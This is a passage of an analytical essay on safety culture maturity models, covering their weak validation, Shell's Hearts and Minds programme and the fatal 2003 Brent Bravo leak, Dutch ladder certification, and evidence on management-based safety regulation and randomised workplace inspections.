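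A larger test also found fewer than five groups. Harris's *Validating a Safety Culture Instrument* analysed an existing maturity framework using more than 800 questionnaires, mostly from managers at a global oil and gas services company who had just finished a two-day training course. The analysis produced three factors, which may be themes that cut across the levels rather than three rungs. Still, the result makes it harder to claim that people's answers naturally divide into five levels.

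Guldenmund's questionnaire offers some support for the ladder's distinction between the calculative and proactive stages. This support is more interesting because the questionnaire was not designed around the five stages. Employees' answers about senior managers fell into two groups. One covered conventional safety management, such as providing equipment, insisting on inspections and fixing hazards, and the other covered proactive management, such as sharing information and trying to improve before anything went wrong. Among fieldworkers, conventional management was associated with less rule-breaking, and proactive management with more initiative, such as discussing an unfamiliar job before starting it. This resembles the difference between the two stages. But all the answers came from the same people on the same form, so a contented employee may have rated both managers and colleagues favourably.

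### What the reviews found

Goncalves Filho and Waterson reviewed 41 publications to see how far the builders of these models had tested them. The main purpose was to build or adapt a model in 33 publications, to apply one in four, to examine validity in two and to examine reliability in two. The table shows how many publications reported each kind of check.

| Check | What it asks | Publications, out of 41 |
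|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Are the results consistent? | 11 |
| Face validity | Does it look to experts like a measure of safety culture? | 14 |
| Content validity | Do experts think it covers the right parts? | 14 |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | 4 |
| Discriminant validity | Does it differ from measures of other things? | 2 |

Eighteen publications, or 44%, reported no check. Only one, a 2007 project in Canada by Fleming, reported reliability and all four kinds of validity. Fleming based his tools on site audits instead of questionnaires.

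The more common checks are also the weaker ones. Face and content validity depend on asking people whether the tool seems right. Researchers often assess reliability with Cronbach's alpha, a number that approaches 1 when people who agree with one question also agree with the related ones. A high alpha does not show that two assessors would put the same company on the same rung. Guldenmund's questionnaire had high alphas, between 0.83 and 0.95, but its results for the company differed from the matrix's. Goncalves Filho and Waterson doubted that results from group discussions would be easy to compare between groups, and said that repeating an assessment later might give a different result.

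Later work hasn't improved matters much. Curti and colleagues covered 17 studies, from a search that ran from 2021 to early 2024. Twelve of the studies developed a new or adapted model. Researchers had tested five of the twelve for reliability and validated two, one for Indonesian hospitals and the other for an Indonesian coal power business. They validated the models with factor analysis, which checks whether questions group together as their designers intended and is related to the method Hudson and colleagues used. Curti and colleagues wrote that organisations in any sector could use these two models, which seems to go further than that evidence supports. Mulyasari, Ciptomulyono and Sudiarno (2023), in *A Critical Review of Safety Culture Maturity Model Tools*, looked at 52 articles and also concluded that many needed better tests of validity and reliability. The three reviews agree, but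 their findings aren't independent because they overlap in period and subject.

The steady supply of new models is also a problem. If most researchers build their own ladder, few repeat anyone else's tests, so evidence about any one tool doesn't accumulate. Some models may be good, but nobody can tell which.

### Assessments and later accidents

None of the checks in the table tests whether organisations on higher rungs have fewer accidents, which is the main thing most people would want a rung to indicate.

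Employees on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, completed a safety culture survey in 2003. In 2004 the platform had a very serious gas blowout, which led to two investigations, one of them by the Norwegian Petroleum Safety Authority. This gave Antonsen, in *Assessing safety culture*, a rare chance to compare a survey with later investigation reports. The survey had given a favourable picture of the platform, but the investigators gave a critical one. Goncalves Filho and Waterson describe the two accounts as "dramatically different" and report that Antonsen came to doubt whether such assessments can predict anything.

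Hindsight may explain some of the difference. Investigators who know that a well has blown out look for weaknesses, and they would probably find some on a platform where nothing had happened. A year also passed between the survey and the incident, and the survey did not place the platform on Hudson's ladder. Even so, the survey should have given people who read it in 2003 some reason to worry about Snorre Alpha, and it did not.

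By contrast, Guldenmund's company was reactive and had no safety management system, yet according to its own records it had gone 70 years without a severe injury or death. Its managers took this as proof that moving up the ladder wasn't worth the money. Guldenmund gave much of the credit to a responsible workforce, but acknowledged that the record might be mostly luck.

Neither Goncalves Filho and Waterson nor Curti and colleagues report a study that placed organisations on the ladder and then found that those on higher rungs had fewer major accidents. The first review called for research on how maturity assessments correlate with safety outcomes, and said that such research was possible. It is possible for minor injuries, but major accidents are so rare that even a large study could miss a real difference. Suppose a calculative site has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a major accident each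 year, and a proactive site has half that risk. A researcher who followed a thousand sites of each kind for ten years would expect about ten accidents in the first group and five in the second. With 15 accidents in all, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about three times in ten even if the rungs made no difference. A real benefit could therefore go undetected for a long time, so the missing evidence does not show that the ladder is wrong. But without that evidence, nobody can cite a company's rung to show that a disaster there is unlikely.

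### A measurement or a way to start a discussion

Goncalves Filho and Waterson also object to the ladder itself, apart from the thin testing. They think it encourages people to see safety as a steady journey upwards, like the old histories in which each century is freer and wiser than the last. In practice employees' beliefs about safety can grow, fade and relapse within a short time, as workloads, budgets and policies change. Hudson described relapses himself, so the objection applies more to the picture of a ladder than to everything he said about it. (Whether companies can climb it at all, as the safety researcher Andrew Hale asked, is a separate question.)

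They found little theory behind the models as well. A ladder implies that something drives an organisation from one stage to the next, but few of the publications tried to explain what that is or connected their model to existing theories of accidents. Hudson's remark that beliefs lag behind new procedures is the beginning of an explanation. Without a fuller one, the ladder makes hardly any predictions that could turn out false, because it can describe a company whether it moves up, stays put or slides back.

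Scores can also be gamed. When companies compare scores with one another, or head office ranks its sites, managers have a reason to produce a good score, and they can do so without lying. In Guldenmund's company, inviting only the management team to the workshop would have raised the result by about half a rung. A manager could also leave out an awkward aspect, or choose the conversion rule that rounds up.

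The best reply to these doubts is that the ladder is more useful for getting people talking than for measuring. Goncalves Filho and Waterson suggest that the process of using a maturity model may matter more than the result. They borrow a distinction from Wilson's 1987 writing on job attitude surveys. A formal questionnaire collects plenty of data but involves people very little, whereas an informal discussion involves them a great deal and can make them feel that the conclusions are theirs. On this view, the ladder belongs with the discussions. If a manager ticks "proactive" for communication and a fitter ticks "reactive", the average of their answers may mean nothing, but they have a specific disagreement to discuss and might learn why nobody hears what happened to the near-miss cards.

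Using the matrix to prompt discussion answers most of the statistical complaints, because a discussion doesn't need evenly spaced rungs. A company that wants to find out where its people disagree can ignore the score. But a regulator needs the score to compare two companies, and anybody who wants to know whether a new law has moved a company up a rung needs a score that means the same thing before and after. The discussion also has to take place inside the organisation, among people who know how the work is done. An outsider who has only an AI developer's published safety framework can check it against the description of a calculative company, but can't ask the people who do the work.

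## What happened when companies tried to climb further

By the end of the 1990s Shell had its management systems running and wanted to get past the calculative stage. It tried to do this through a programme called Hearts and Minds, which Hudson, Parker and colleagues presented at an industry conference in 2000. According to the title of their paper, the programme aimed to create intrinsic motivation for health, safety and environmental work, which means wanting to do the work for its own sake. A fitter with this motivation will test a valve on a night shift even when nobody is going to check, while one who does it only to win a prize or avoid a warning may stop once those incentives are removed.

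Hudson (2014), in *The Human Factor*, traces the programme to Tripod, a research project on the causes of accidents that Shell funded from 1987. Tripod was mainly about major accidents, and workers' personal safety came second. The researchers then asked why people do the things that lead to accidents, which brought them to the study of culture.

One of the programme's tools is the matrix that Guldenmund used. People may learn from it which rung they are on, but it doesn't get them to the next one. For that, Hudson wanted a theory of how people change, and he took one from addiction treatment.

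### A change model from addiction treatment

Hudson borrowed the theory from Prochaska and DiClemente, psychologists who had described how people give up smoking, drinking, drugs or overeating. At first a smoker sees no need to stop (precontemplation). Later she thinks about stopping but does nothing (contemplation). She then starts to prepare, for example by keeping no cigarettes in the house, and often slips back (preparation). Finally she stops (action) and has to avoid starting again (maintenance). The right help depends on the stage, since a detailed plan for quitting doesn't help somebody who sees no reason to quit.

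For organisations, Hudson expanded this into 14 steps in four phases.

| Phase | Steps |
|---|---|
| Awareness | People learn that something better exists, come to want it, find it sensible and find it achievable. They hear about others who have succeeded and form their own picture of the new state. |
| Planning | The people involved write their own plan, choose their own signs of progress and all commit to it. |
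| Action | They carry out the plan, review it with the emphasis on what went well, and rework it where necessary. |
| Maintenance | Managers review progress at intervals fixed in advance and check whether people now hold the new values and beliefs. |

Hudson thought that companies usually rush or skip the first two phases. Senior managers, a corporate department or a consultant write the plan, then hand it to people who never agreed that anything was wrong. As he read the research on motivation, people change when they feel a personal need to, believe that they can, and control how they do it. A plan from above might persuade workers of the need, but it takes away their control. This is why workers write their own plans under the model.

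The supervisors in the earlier example signed work permits without walking to the valve. If head office set a target of 100% checked valves, they would soon report 100%, whether or not they had checked. Under Hudson's model, they would first hear from a site where crews test every valve and explain what stops them from doing the same. They would then write their own plan for removing the obstacle and choose a measure whose result they wanted to know, such as how many of 20 randomly chosen valves are locked.

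A company isn't much like a smoker, though. A smoker decides for herself and can easily tell whether she has stopped. In a company, some people have far more power than others, and Hudson himself thought resistant managers could defeat a willing workforce. He also thought that nobody who has become aware of the need to change can go all the way back to precontemplation. That may be true of a person, but a company can lose that awareness when the people who had it leave.

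The model also looks a lot like the management systems it was supposed to improve on. Hudson acknowledged that it was very similar to the "plan, do, check" loop and said a company could use it just as well to cut costs. A calculative company could therefore run Hearts and Minds as one more procedure, booking the workshops, signing the plans and scheduling the reviews. It would discover this only at the last of the 14 steps, the check on what people believe, which is also the hardest to carry out.

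### Injury figures from 1985 to 1999

Hudson's main evidence that safety had improved is a chart of lost-time injuries (those that keep somebody off work) per million hours worked. The rates for Shell and for the whole industry both fell substantially between 1985 and 1999. Hudson was right not to treat the chart as proof that management systems worked.

The two lines are not independent, because Shell accounted for about 30% of the industry figure. Suppose that Shell and everyone else start at 5.0 injuries per million hours, and that Shell then improves to 2.0 while nobody else improves at all:

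Industry average: (0.3 × 2.0) + (0.7 × 5.0) = 4.1

The industry line falls by 18% even though only one company has changed. Shell's real share of the improvement could have been larger or smaller than this, but if Shell improved faster than the rest, the industry line overstates how widely safety improved.

The other difficulty, which Hudson reported, is that a company can lower its lost-time rate by putting injured workers on restricted work. Suppose a company has 20 lost-time injuries in five million hours, a rate of 4.0 per million hours. The next year it has 20 similar injuries over the same hours, but asks ten of the injured workers to do light duties. Its lost-time rate falls to 2.0, though nobody is safer. A rate that also counted those ten would still be 4.0. Hudson's source for the company where this happened was a confidential 1995 paper on accidents at NAM, a Dutch gas producer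 that Shell co-owns, so outsiders can't check how much of the fall this practice explains. The chart also doesn't show how many other companies did the same.

The chart ends in 1999, when Hearts and Minds was only getting started, so it couldn't show whether the programme worked even if it were perfect. It is evidence about the earlier steps, which were the eleven safety principles and the management systems. Independent studies that compare accidents before and after Hearts and Minds, or at sites with and without it, are hard to find.

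The chart also leaves out the major accidents that Tripod set out to explain. A platform with few minor injuries can still have a badly corroded gas pipe.

### The patch on Brent Bravo

In 1999, the last year on Hudson's chart, a senior Shell auditor named Bill Campbell led a safety review of the company's North Sea platforms. Oil Change International's *Can you be sure of Shell* (2006), a campaign group's summary of a Guardian story, quotes his report as finding "falsification of maintenance records for safety critical equipment" and routine maintenance that staff had not done. Campbell later told Upstream, a trade newspaper, that directors of Shell's British arm had approved a policy requiring platform managers to stop any work that might cause an unplanned shutdown. He also said he had warned the company that an accident was bound to happen. Shell denied operating at high levels of risk.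 In CorpWatch's *UK: Shell 'Ignored Accident Warning'*, a reposted news report, Shell said it had responded to the review with a detailed improvement plan.

Campbell was in dispute with his former employer, and these accounts are second-hand. The evidence about what happened on the Brent Bravo platform four years later is much stronger. Sheriff Colin Harris described the events in *Fatal Accident Inquiry* (2006) after hearing from 61 witnesses over 38 days.

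In November 2002 a technician noticed oily water dripping from a one-millimetre hole in a drain pipe. The pipe ran through the utility shaft, a confined space inside one of the platform's concrete legs, and counted as safety-critical because it sometimes carried hydrocarbons. A mechanic covered the hole with a piece of neoprene rubber and two hose clips. This broke Shell's own standards, since neoprene deteriorates in contact with oil, and he did the job without a work permit. Over the next ten months a lot of people dealt with the patch:

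- **November 2002:** the platform's inspector entered it in a register as number 86. He believed that he had asked the engineers onshore to approve it, but they had no record of a request.
- **February 2003:** the inspector audited the register, noticed that the approval was missing and wrote to a colleague onshore about it.
- **June:** somebody surveyed the pipe so that a replacement section could go in.
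- **17 August:** two technicians saw water spraying two or three feet from the patch. The control room was flushing the pipe at the time, and decided to finish because the job was nearly done.
- **21 August and 3 September:** supervisors told the next crew in their handover notes that the repair had "failed and is leaking badly".
- **4 September:** an engineer onshore requested a new section of pipe, with the highest priority, within a month.

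On 11 September Keith Moncrieff, 45, and Sean McCue, 22, went down the shaft with a piece of rubber and a borrowed screwdriver, apparently to replace the old patch. A colleague offered to stand guard at the entrance, but Moncrieff said he couldn't have a sentry because he didn't have a permit. A permit would have required the crew to isolate and drain the pipe first, which they could have done without stopping production.

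One of the clips came loose, and liquid sprayed out through a hole that corrosion had widened to more than two centimetres. The gas alarms shut the platform down, but an emergency valve that should have closed had seized open. The valve had caused problems for three years. In July a review had cancelled a work order for it, on the grounds that the valve itself worked and only the mechanism that moved it was faulty. In August it failed a test, and the platform started up again anyway. About 19 tonnes of hydrocarbons poured into the shaft, and both men died from breathing the vapour.

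The leak was recorded in a register, an audit, two handover notes and an urgent request, but the pipe stayed in use throughout. This looks very much like Westrum's bureaucratic type, where people hear bad news but don't act on it. But people also ignored the rules when they fitted the patch and when they went to replace it. Hudson later wrote that a company is calculative only once people use its systems. By that test, the permit system on Brent Bravo was at best halfway to calculative that day, more than a decade after Piper Alpha.

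The deaths suggest that Shell had not finished with the calculative stage and was not ready to move on to changing beliefs. They may not reflect on Hearts and Minds itself, since it isn't clear that the programme had reached the platform by 2003.

### Shell after 2003

In 2005 a court fined Shell £900,000 after it admitted three breaches of health and safety law. The company said it felt "100% responsible" for the deaths, according to Energy Voice. Energy News Bulletin's *Shell admits safety shortcomings in double fatality* quotes a description of the failings that Shell's own report identified. These included the priority given to safety-critical maintenance, as well as hazard identification and risk assessment, which are the first two steps of Shell's hazard analysis.

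Most of the changes Sheriff Harris lists are better procedures: an electronic permit system, stricter approval for temporary repairs and a new owner for the repair register. These are sensible, and a calculative company would make them too. Shell also replaced the pipe with corrosion-resistant material and started a project to move the crude oil lines out of the shaft. Those two changes reduce the danger whatever the crew believes about safety, which is closer to what Hopkins recommends.

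Similar problems recurred. The Herald counted 21 prohibition and improvement notices that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had served on Shell since 2005. On the Clipper rig, inspectors found in 2006 and again in 2007 that Shell had not put enough resources into maintenance. In May 2017, gas escaped into a leg of Brent Charlie, another platform in the Brent field, with 176 people on board. HSE's *Shell UK fined £560,000 following major hydrocarbon release* attributes the release to deficiencies in Shell's safety management system. The gas leaked from corroded pipework that Shell had installed for short-term use and should have removed in 2010.

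By then Hearts and Minds had existed for well over a decade. Shell might have had more accidents without it, and other companies had similar trouble. A Channel 4 News report reposted by JOIFF, an organisation for industrial emergency services, says that HSE visited nearly 100 North Sea platforms and that more than half fell short of the required maintenance standards. It also says that the workforce on five Shell platforms had accused their managers of a "severe lack of commitment to safety". A programme that depends on trust between workers and managers would have been hard to run there. Goncalves Filho and Waterson cite a more general criticism by Henriqson and colleagues, who argue that treating safety as a widely shared norm hides real conflicts between employees and managers.

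### A rung as a condition for bidding

Large oil companies also depend on contractors, and Hudson thought it was worthwhile for a company to help its contractors build their own management systems, even contributing to the cost. Some clients in the Netherlands instead asked contractors to prove which rung of the ladder they were on. ProRail, which manages the Dutch railway network, started the scheme with several contractors in July 2012 and passed it to NEN, the national standards body, in 2016. According to NEN's *Safety Culture Ladder Manual 5.0* (2023), organisations in any sector can now use it.

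A company first assesses which of the five steps it is on. It then hires a certification firm, such as TÜV NORD, whose auditors mostly interview people and watch them work. An agreement by BG BAU (2020), the accident insurer for the German construction industry, describes the audits for cases where the electricity grid operator TenneT requires the certificate. Auditors come every year, visit both the office and the building site, and do substantially more interviews and observations than for BG BAU's own certificate for safety management systems.

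This is an improvement on counting fire extinguishers, because an auditor who talks to a fitter might hear that nobody checks the valves. But BG BAU also estimates that its management-system certificate covers 80–90% of the ladder's themes. Although the two audits may treat those themes very differently, the overlap suggests that a company with a thorough management system has already prepared for most of what the ladder's auditors will ask about.

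The scheme was voluntary at first, in that nobody had to bid for work from a client that wanted the certificate. According to DEKRA's *The Safety Culture Ladder in the construction industry*, from 1 July 2026 companies that had signed a Dutch governance code on construction safety would have to demonstrate step 3 when they took part in tenders.

Step 3 is the middle of the ladder. Kiwa's *Safety Culture Ladder* says an organisation at this step has safety regulations and takes responsibility, "but often out of self-interest", and that safety culture is mainly a concern of higher management. This is very close to Hudson's calculative stage. The requirement therefore gives a contractor on step 2 a good commercial reason to reach step 3, but no reason to climb further unless a client gives extra credit for step 4.

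Certification also makes it riskier for employees to answer honestly. In Guldenmund's workshops, an employee who ticked "reactive" started a discussion, but telling an auditor the same thing may lose the company a contract, and both the employee and his manager know it. The certification firms have an interest in the scheme too. DEKRA's *Safety culture ladder* markets the certificate as an advantage in tenders, and Kiwa sells a training course to prepare companies for it. None of this is improper, and preparing for an audit can lead a company to fix real problems, but a contractor with limited time could easily spend it rehearsing for the interviews.

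It is unclear whether contractors do this, because published research on it is hard to find. Comparisons of accident records before and after certification, which would test the certifiers' claim that the ladder makes work safer, are also hard to find. Steijn (2024) interviewed experts in safety culture research and practice and found a gap between the two, with too little evidence from companies' improvement programmes reaching the researchers who could evaluate it. The available evidence on ladder scores is discouraging. *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* reports that higher ladder scores predicted worse safety outcomes, and describes a helicopter squadron that had an accident just after a ladder assessment.

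### Whether companies can climb, and whether they need to

In 2006 Andrew Hale pointed out that little was known about whether companies can climb the scale, or whether reaching the calculative stage would be enough. Twenty years later neither question has a good answer. Shell tried to climb, but its best figures come from before the attempt. The Dutch scheme records companies moving up a step, but a higher certificate could reflect either a better culture or better preparation.

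Hale's second question is the more difficult one for Hudson. Sheriff Harris listed three precautions that might have saved the two men on Brent Bravo: a properly engineered repair, which Shell's standards already required; a replacement section of pipe within a reasonable time, which its maintenance staff had already requested; and a work permit, which its permit rules already required. The men might therefore have lived if people had used the system Shell already had, without anyone becoming generative.

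Hudson could fairly reply that people use a system when no auditor is on board only if they believe in it. If so, even a calculative system needs some of the belief that he placed higher up the ladder. Alternatively, clear limits, enough maintenance staff and a supervisor who lets no one into the shaft without a permit might be enough, whatever the crew thinks about safety. A test would have to compare sites that tried each approach and follow them long enough to see serious accidents.

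## How a legal mandate can raise an organisation to the calculative stage

A company can start using a safety system without believing in it. It can make itself take safety seriously by setting up deliberate procedures, and a regulator can impose such procedures on managers who would never have chosen them. Hudson thought legislation usually gives companies their first push up the ladder, although some start by themselves. He expected pathological companies to respond, if at all, only to "old-fashioned legalistic control and threats", and he saw regulators as a barrier only at the higher stages of the ladder.

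### From a threatened fine to a working system

A legal mandate first changes the price of neglect. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, modelled a company that cares only about money and has two decisions to make: whether to study its hazards and write a plan, and then whether to carry the plan out. It writes a plan if

expected gain from the plan − cost of planning > − expected penalty for not planning

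Once it has a plan, it carries it out if

actual gain from the plan > − expected penalty for ignoring the plan

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The gain can be negative, and the company learns the size of the gain only by doing the planning.

A hypothetical paint factory owner has never studied how his solvent store might catch fire. A study would cost £20,000, and he sees a 10% chance that it would turn up something worth £100,000 to him. The expected benefit is £10,000, which is £10,000 less than the cost, so he doesn't commission the study. Then a law requires one, with a fine of £75,000 for not having it and a one in five chance that an inspector will notice. The expected penalty is £15,000, which is more than the £10,000 he expects to lose on the study, so he pays for it.

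If the study finds a leaking seal that wastes solvent, he will mend it without further threat, because that saves him money. If it finds that the store needs a fire wall, which would protect the neighbours but cost him £30,000 more than it saves, he will build it only if the expected penalty for ignoring his own plan exceeds £30,000. Coglianese and Lazer thought that in most cases a regulator has to enforce both the planning and the follow-through.

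There is a catch, which they also noticed. An owner who expects to have to act on bad news has a reason not to look for it. If the paint manufacturer sees a 50% chance that the study will force him to build the wall, his sum changes:

(10% × £100,000) − (50% × £30,000) − £20,000 = −£25,000

He would now rather skip the study and risk the £15,000 penalty. A regulator who gets stricter about following plans therefore also has to get stricter about not having one.

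The owner still cares no more about fire than he did at the start. He makes the same kind of calculation as the managers who bought and then dropped the gas detector, except that the law has added another factor. The model therefore suits the lower rungs, where nobody can count on goodwill.

The plan then requires somebody to look at the hazards. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a rule of this kind in 1992, after the 1984 disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Companies that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals must work out what could go wrong in each process, rank the processes by factors such as how many workers an accident could affect, and write procedures for normal operation and emergencies. The people doing this usually know things about their plant that an inspector would miss.

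A mandate can also require continuing work. The OSHA rule requires a company to certify its operating procedures every year and arrange an audit every three years, so the company needs someone with the time and budget to do this. After a few years it has a safety adviser, records and a safety budget, which are much of what Hudson's table lists for the calculative stage. A later manager would have to make a deliberate decision to abolish them.

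Finally, a required safety plan lets outsiders see what is missing. US food inspectors may read a meat plant's plan and all the related records. In 2000–01 the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44, of which 42 had an incomplete hazard analysis. This is discouraging, because most of the plants had skimped on the part of the planning that was supposed to make them think. But the reviewers could find the omissions only because each plant had to have an analysis for them to read. The reviews were also slow, and officials at two of the largest inspection offices thought they might need up to five more years to review every plan in their areas.

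### Four kinds of rule

Only some kinds of safety law require a company to have a system. Coglianese and Lazer distinguish the first three kinds in the table, although they call prescriptive rules "technology-based". The fourth is the regime Lord Cullen proposed after Piper Alpha.

| Kind of rule | What the company must do | Example | What an inspector checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Take a stated measure | A minimum number of fire extinguishers | Whether the measure is there |
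| Performance-based | Reach a stated result by any method | A limit on workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical | The result |
| Management-based | Analyse its own risks and plan how to control them | Food safety plans in US meat plants | The plan, the records and some of the work |
| Goal-setting with a safety case | Meet a broad goal and show, with evidence, that it does | North Sea oil platforms after Piper Alpha | Whether the argument holds |

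The food safety plans follow a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A plant that makes cooked chicken draws a flow chart of its production and marks the points, such as the oven, where it can remove or reduce a hazard. It sets a limit for each point, for example a minimum temperature, and decides how often to check it. If a batch misses a limit, the plant has to find out why, prevent a repeat and keep unsafe food off the market. The regulator leaves the choice of control points and limits to the plant.

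The last two kinds overlap, because Cullen also wanted every company to run a management system, but they differ in who has to act first. A US meat plant can start work without approval for its plan, though an inspector may find fault with the plan later. With a safety case, the company has to convince the authorities that its operation is acceptably safe, and it may have to stop operating if it can't.

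Prescriptive rules work best when companies are alike and their technology is stable, so that a regulator can find one measure that works for all of them. Performance-based rules need a result that somebody can measure cheaply and in time. Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based rules mainly where neither condition holds. In food production, for example, laboratory results may arrive after the meat has left the plant, and the US Food and Drug Administration remarked that no two juice makers use the same ingredients, technique and premises. Major accidents are even harder to regulate by performance, because the regulator could measure the result only after an accident had happened. A law that requires an AI developer to write and follow a safety framework is also management-based.

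How far a law can push an organisation up the ladder depends on the kind of rule it imposes. In Hudson's 1999 table, a reactive company already meets basic legal requirements. It can fully comply with a rule about fire extinguishers without having any system, so that rule gives it no reason to become calculative. A management-based rule requires the company to at least set up a system.

A planning duty alone can leave a company with a system that nobody uses, and such a company is still reactive by Hudson's later test. To get the system used, a regulator must also enforce the plan or rely on companies finding the system worthwhile.

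### Safety cases from Flixborough to Cullen

The safety case had already failed once before Cullen took it up. After an explosion destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough in England in 1974, petrochemical companies had to present safety cases for the first time, under rules that covered only British sites on land. An accident at Seveso in Italy in 1976 led to a European directive on major hazards. Hudson recalled that the safety cases of this period were usually "still-born", because companies wrote them and then left them on a shelf.

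He attributed much of this to the regulation of the time. Officials told companies what to do and how to do it, and added requirements after each accident, sometimes against common sense or sound engineering. A company in that position could easily treat the safety case as one more document to hand over.

In 1972 a British committee under Lord Robens had already argued that the state should set goals and leave the methods to companies, and its report led to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Norway's offshore regulator had also moved towards setting goals, influenced by a blow-out on the Ekofisk Bravo platform in 1977 and the loss of the Alexander L. Kielland platform in 1980, which killed 123 people. Cullen combined this approach with the management system and revived the safety case, which he wanted to be a living document that people used as a basis for running the platform.

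Many companies feared that the new requirement would mean a lot more paperwork. Consultants offered to write the safety cases so that the companies' own staff could return to productive work, and some companies waited because the deadline was a long way off. Shell preferred to design its own system before somebody else did, and it applied the same approach to exploration and production on land, which the offshore rules didn't cover.

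The consultants' offer would have defeated much of the purpose. A company that buys its safety case complies with the law, but the people who did the thinking leave when the contract ends. Shell's decision, however, shows that a mandate can have effects well beyond the sites it covers. It also suggests that Shell no longer acted only under threat, so the law may have sped up progress that had already begun.

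The mandate also drew attention away from other dangers. European rules had already required employers to keep a register of hazards, including threats to long-term health. But Hudson reports that Shell did not bring occupational health fully into its management system until around 1998, partly because the offshore safety cases had seemed more urgent.

It is hard to tell how much more the new safety cases were used in practice than the old ones. Hudson, who had helped develop Shell's system, thought it a great improvement. But under the new regime, a rubber patch stayed on a safety-critical pipe on Brent Bravo for ten months.

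### Plants that had to write a plan

Massachusetts offers a fairly pure example of a planning mandate. Its Toxics Use Reduction Act requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to trace where the chemicals go and plan how to use less. A state-authorised planner must certify each plan, but the company doesn't have to carry it out and the public can't read it. In one survey, about 80% of plants nevertheless said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. The model predicts this when a study finds savings that nobody had looked for.

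The state reported that between 1990 and 1999 companies cut their use of toxic chemicals by 41% and their toxic emissions by 87%, and it gave the law part of the credit. Coglianese and Lazer were more cautious, since many other New England states also did better than the national average without a comparable law. Something else, such as new technology or the closure of old plants, may have been reducing pollution across the region.

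Bennear (2007) made a better comparison in *Are management-based regulations effective?*. Fourteen US states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. She tracked just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes at plants under these laws with changes at plants in other states. Plants that had to plan cut their total toxic releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for instance by using less of a chemical.

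Following the same plants over time removes the effect of constant differences between them, such as one state having dirtier industries than another, but not the effect of changing ones. For example, voters and regulators in states that pass planning laws may already have been putting more pressure on polluters each year.

The data also come from a national inventory to which plants report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on pollution-prevention plans, notes that closer monitoring could push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A plant that has just had to trace its chemicals might discover releases it had never counted, which would make a planning law look less effective than it is. A plant that wanted to please the regulator could underreport its releases, which would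 make the law look more effective than it is.

A planning duty may also bring most of its benefits early. Once a plant has mended the leaking seals found in its first study, it has fewer cheap improvements left to find. To keep improving, it would need people who keep searching when the easy savings have run out, a habit Hudson associated with the proactive stage.

Food safety also improved after US meat and poultry plants had to adopt hazard plans in the late 1990s. The share of samples with *Salmonella* fell by between about 10% and 60%, depending on the product. But the same reform introduced testing and set limits for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, so some of the fall may have come from this performance-based rule rather than from the hazard plans. The 47 in-depth reviews make that more plausible, since plants with incomplete hazard analyses may have been responding to the tests.

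### Inspections at random

Bennear's study is about a duty to plan. The threat of enforcement behind such a duty is harder to study, because inspectors usually visit workplaces that have had an accident or a complaint. Injuries at those workplaces tend to be unusually high before the visit, and would tend to fall afterwards even if the inspection had no effect.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which happened to make a fair comparison possible. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar, eligible ones that weren't chosen. Relative to the comparison group, injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost fell by 26%. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals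 of about 2% to 18% for the number of injuries and about 8% to 51% for their cost.

Levine (2012) explained in testimony to Congress that the researchers used workers' compensation claims to measure injuries, because an inspection gives employers no new reason to record those differently. They didn't use the injury logs that employers keep for the regulator, because inspectors often find these incomplete and order the employer to record more, which can make an inspection seem to cause injuries. Levine also reported that the improvement seemed to last at least five years, the longest period they studied. Inspected companies were no more likely to go out of business, with 4.4% not surviving to 2006, compared with 5.6% of the comparison group.

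The study is slightly less random than its title suggests. The regulator picked the inspected companies at random, but the researchers didn't know the exact list it had picked from, so they chose comparison companies by matching on industry, region and size. The U.S. Department of Labor therefore classed the study as nonexperimental and rated its causal evidence "moderate". It accepted that inspections probably accounted for at least part of the fall, because the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

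The same team later studied federal inspections, for which a true lottery had chosen the workplaces to be inspected. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the trial's funder, the sample included 13,251 workplaces. Those chosen by the lottery had 3% fewer injuries that kept somebody off work, over the year of the inspection and the three years after it. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the chosen workplaces, so the funder estimated that an actual inspection reduced these injuries by 4%. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7 times in 100, so the funder called the result suggestive but not yet strong.

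Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, give a higher figure for the federal programme: 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. Part of the gap probably arises because inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, which makes the two groups more alike. A rough correction divides the 3% by the difference in inspection rates:

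3% ÷ (80% − 24%) ≈ 5%

That still leaves some of the gap unexplained, and the two figures cover different periods. An effect between 4% and 9% seems a reasonable reading of this work. Johnson and colleagues also calculated that inspectors could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by visiting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most, and nearly as many by visiting those where they expected the most injuries. This fits Hudson's view that pressure from a regulator matters most near the bottom of the ladder, although a workplace with more injuries also has more to prevent.

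These studies miss one benefit of a mandate, because they count a company that improves for fear of an inspection as uninspected. They also can't show how the inspected companies changed. Levine suggested that an employer might have repaired whatever the inspector objected to, learned something from the visit, or become more aware of safety. A company that fits a guard to a saw and then forgets about it may have fewer injuries for five years without moving up a rung, while one that starts looking for other dangerous saws may well have moved up. The compensation claims would look the same for both, and Bennear's figures for toxic releases have the same limitation.

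Companies might have improved as much without being forced, but the United States' voluntary programme for workplaces with good safety systems is weak evidence of this. Its members have far fewer injuries than their industries' averages, but Levine warned against reading much into the difference, because a low injury rate is a condition of joining and staying in. If a hundred average companies tried the programme's methods and the methods did nothing, some would still have a couple of lucky years and qualify.

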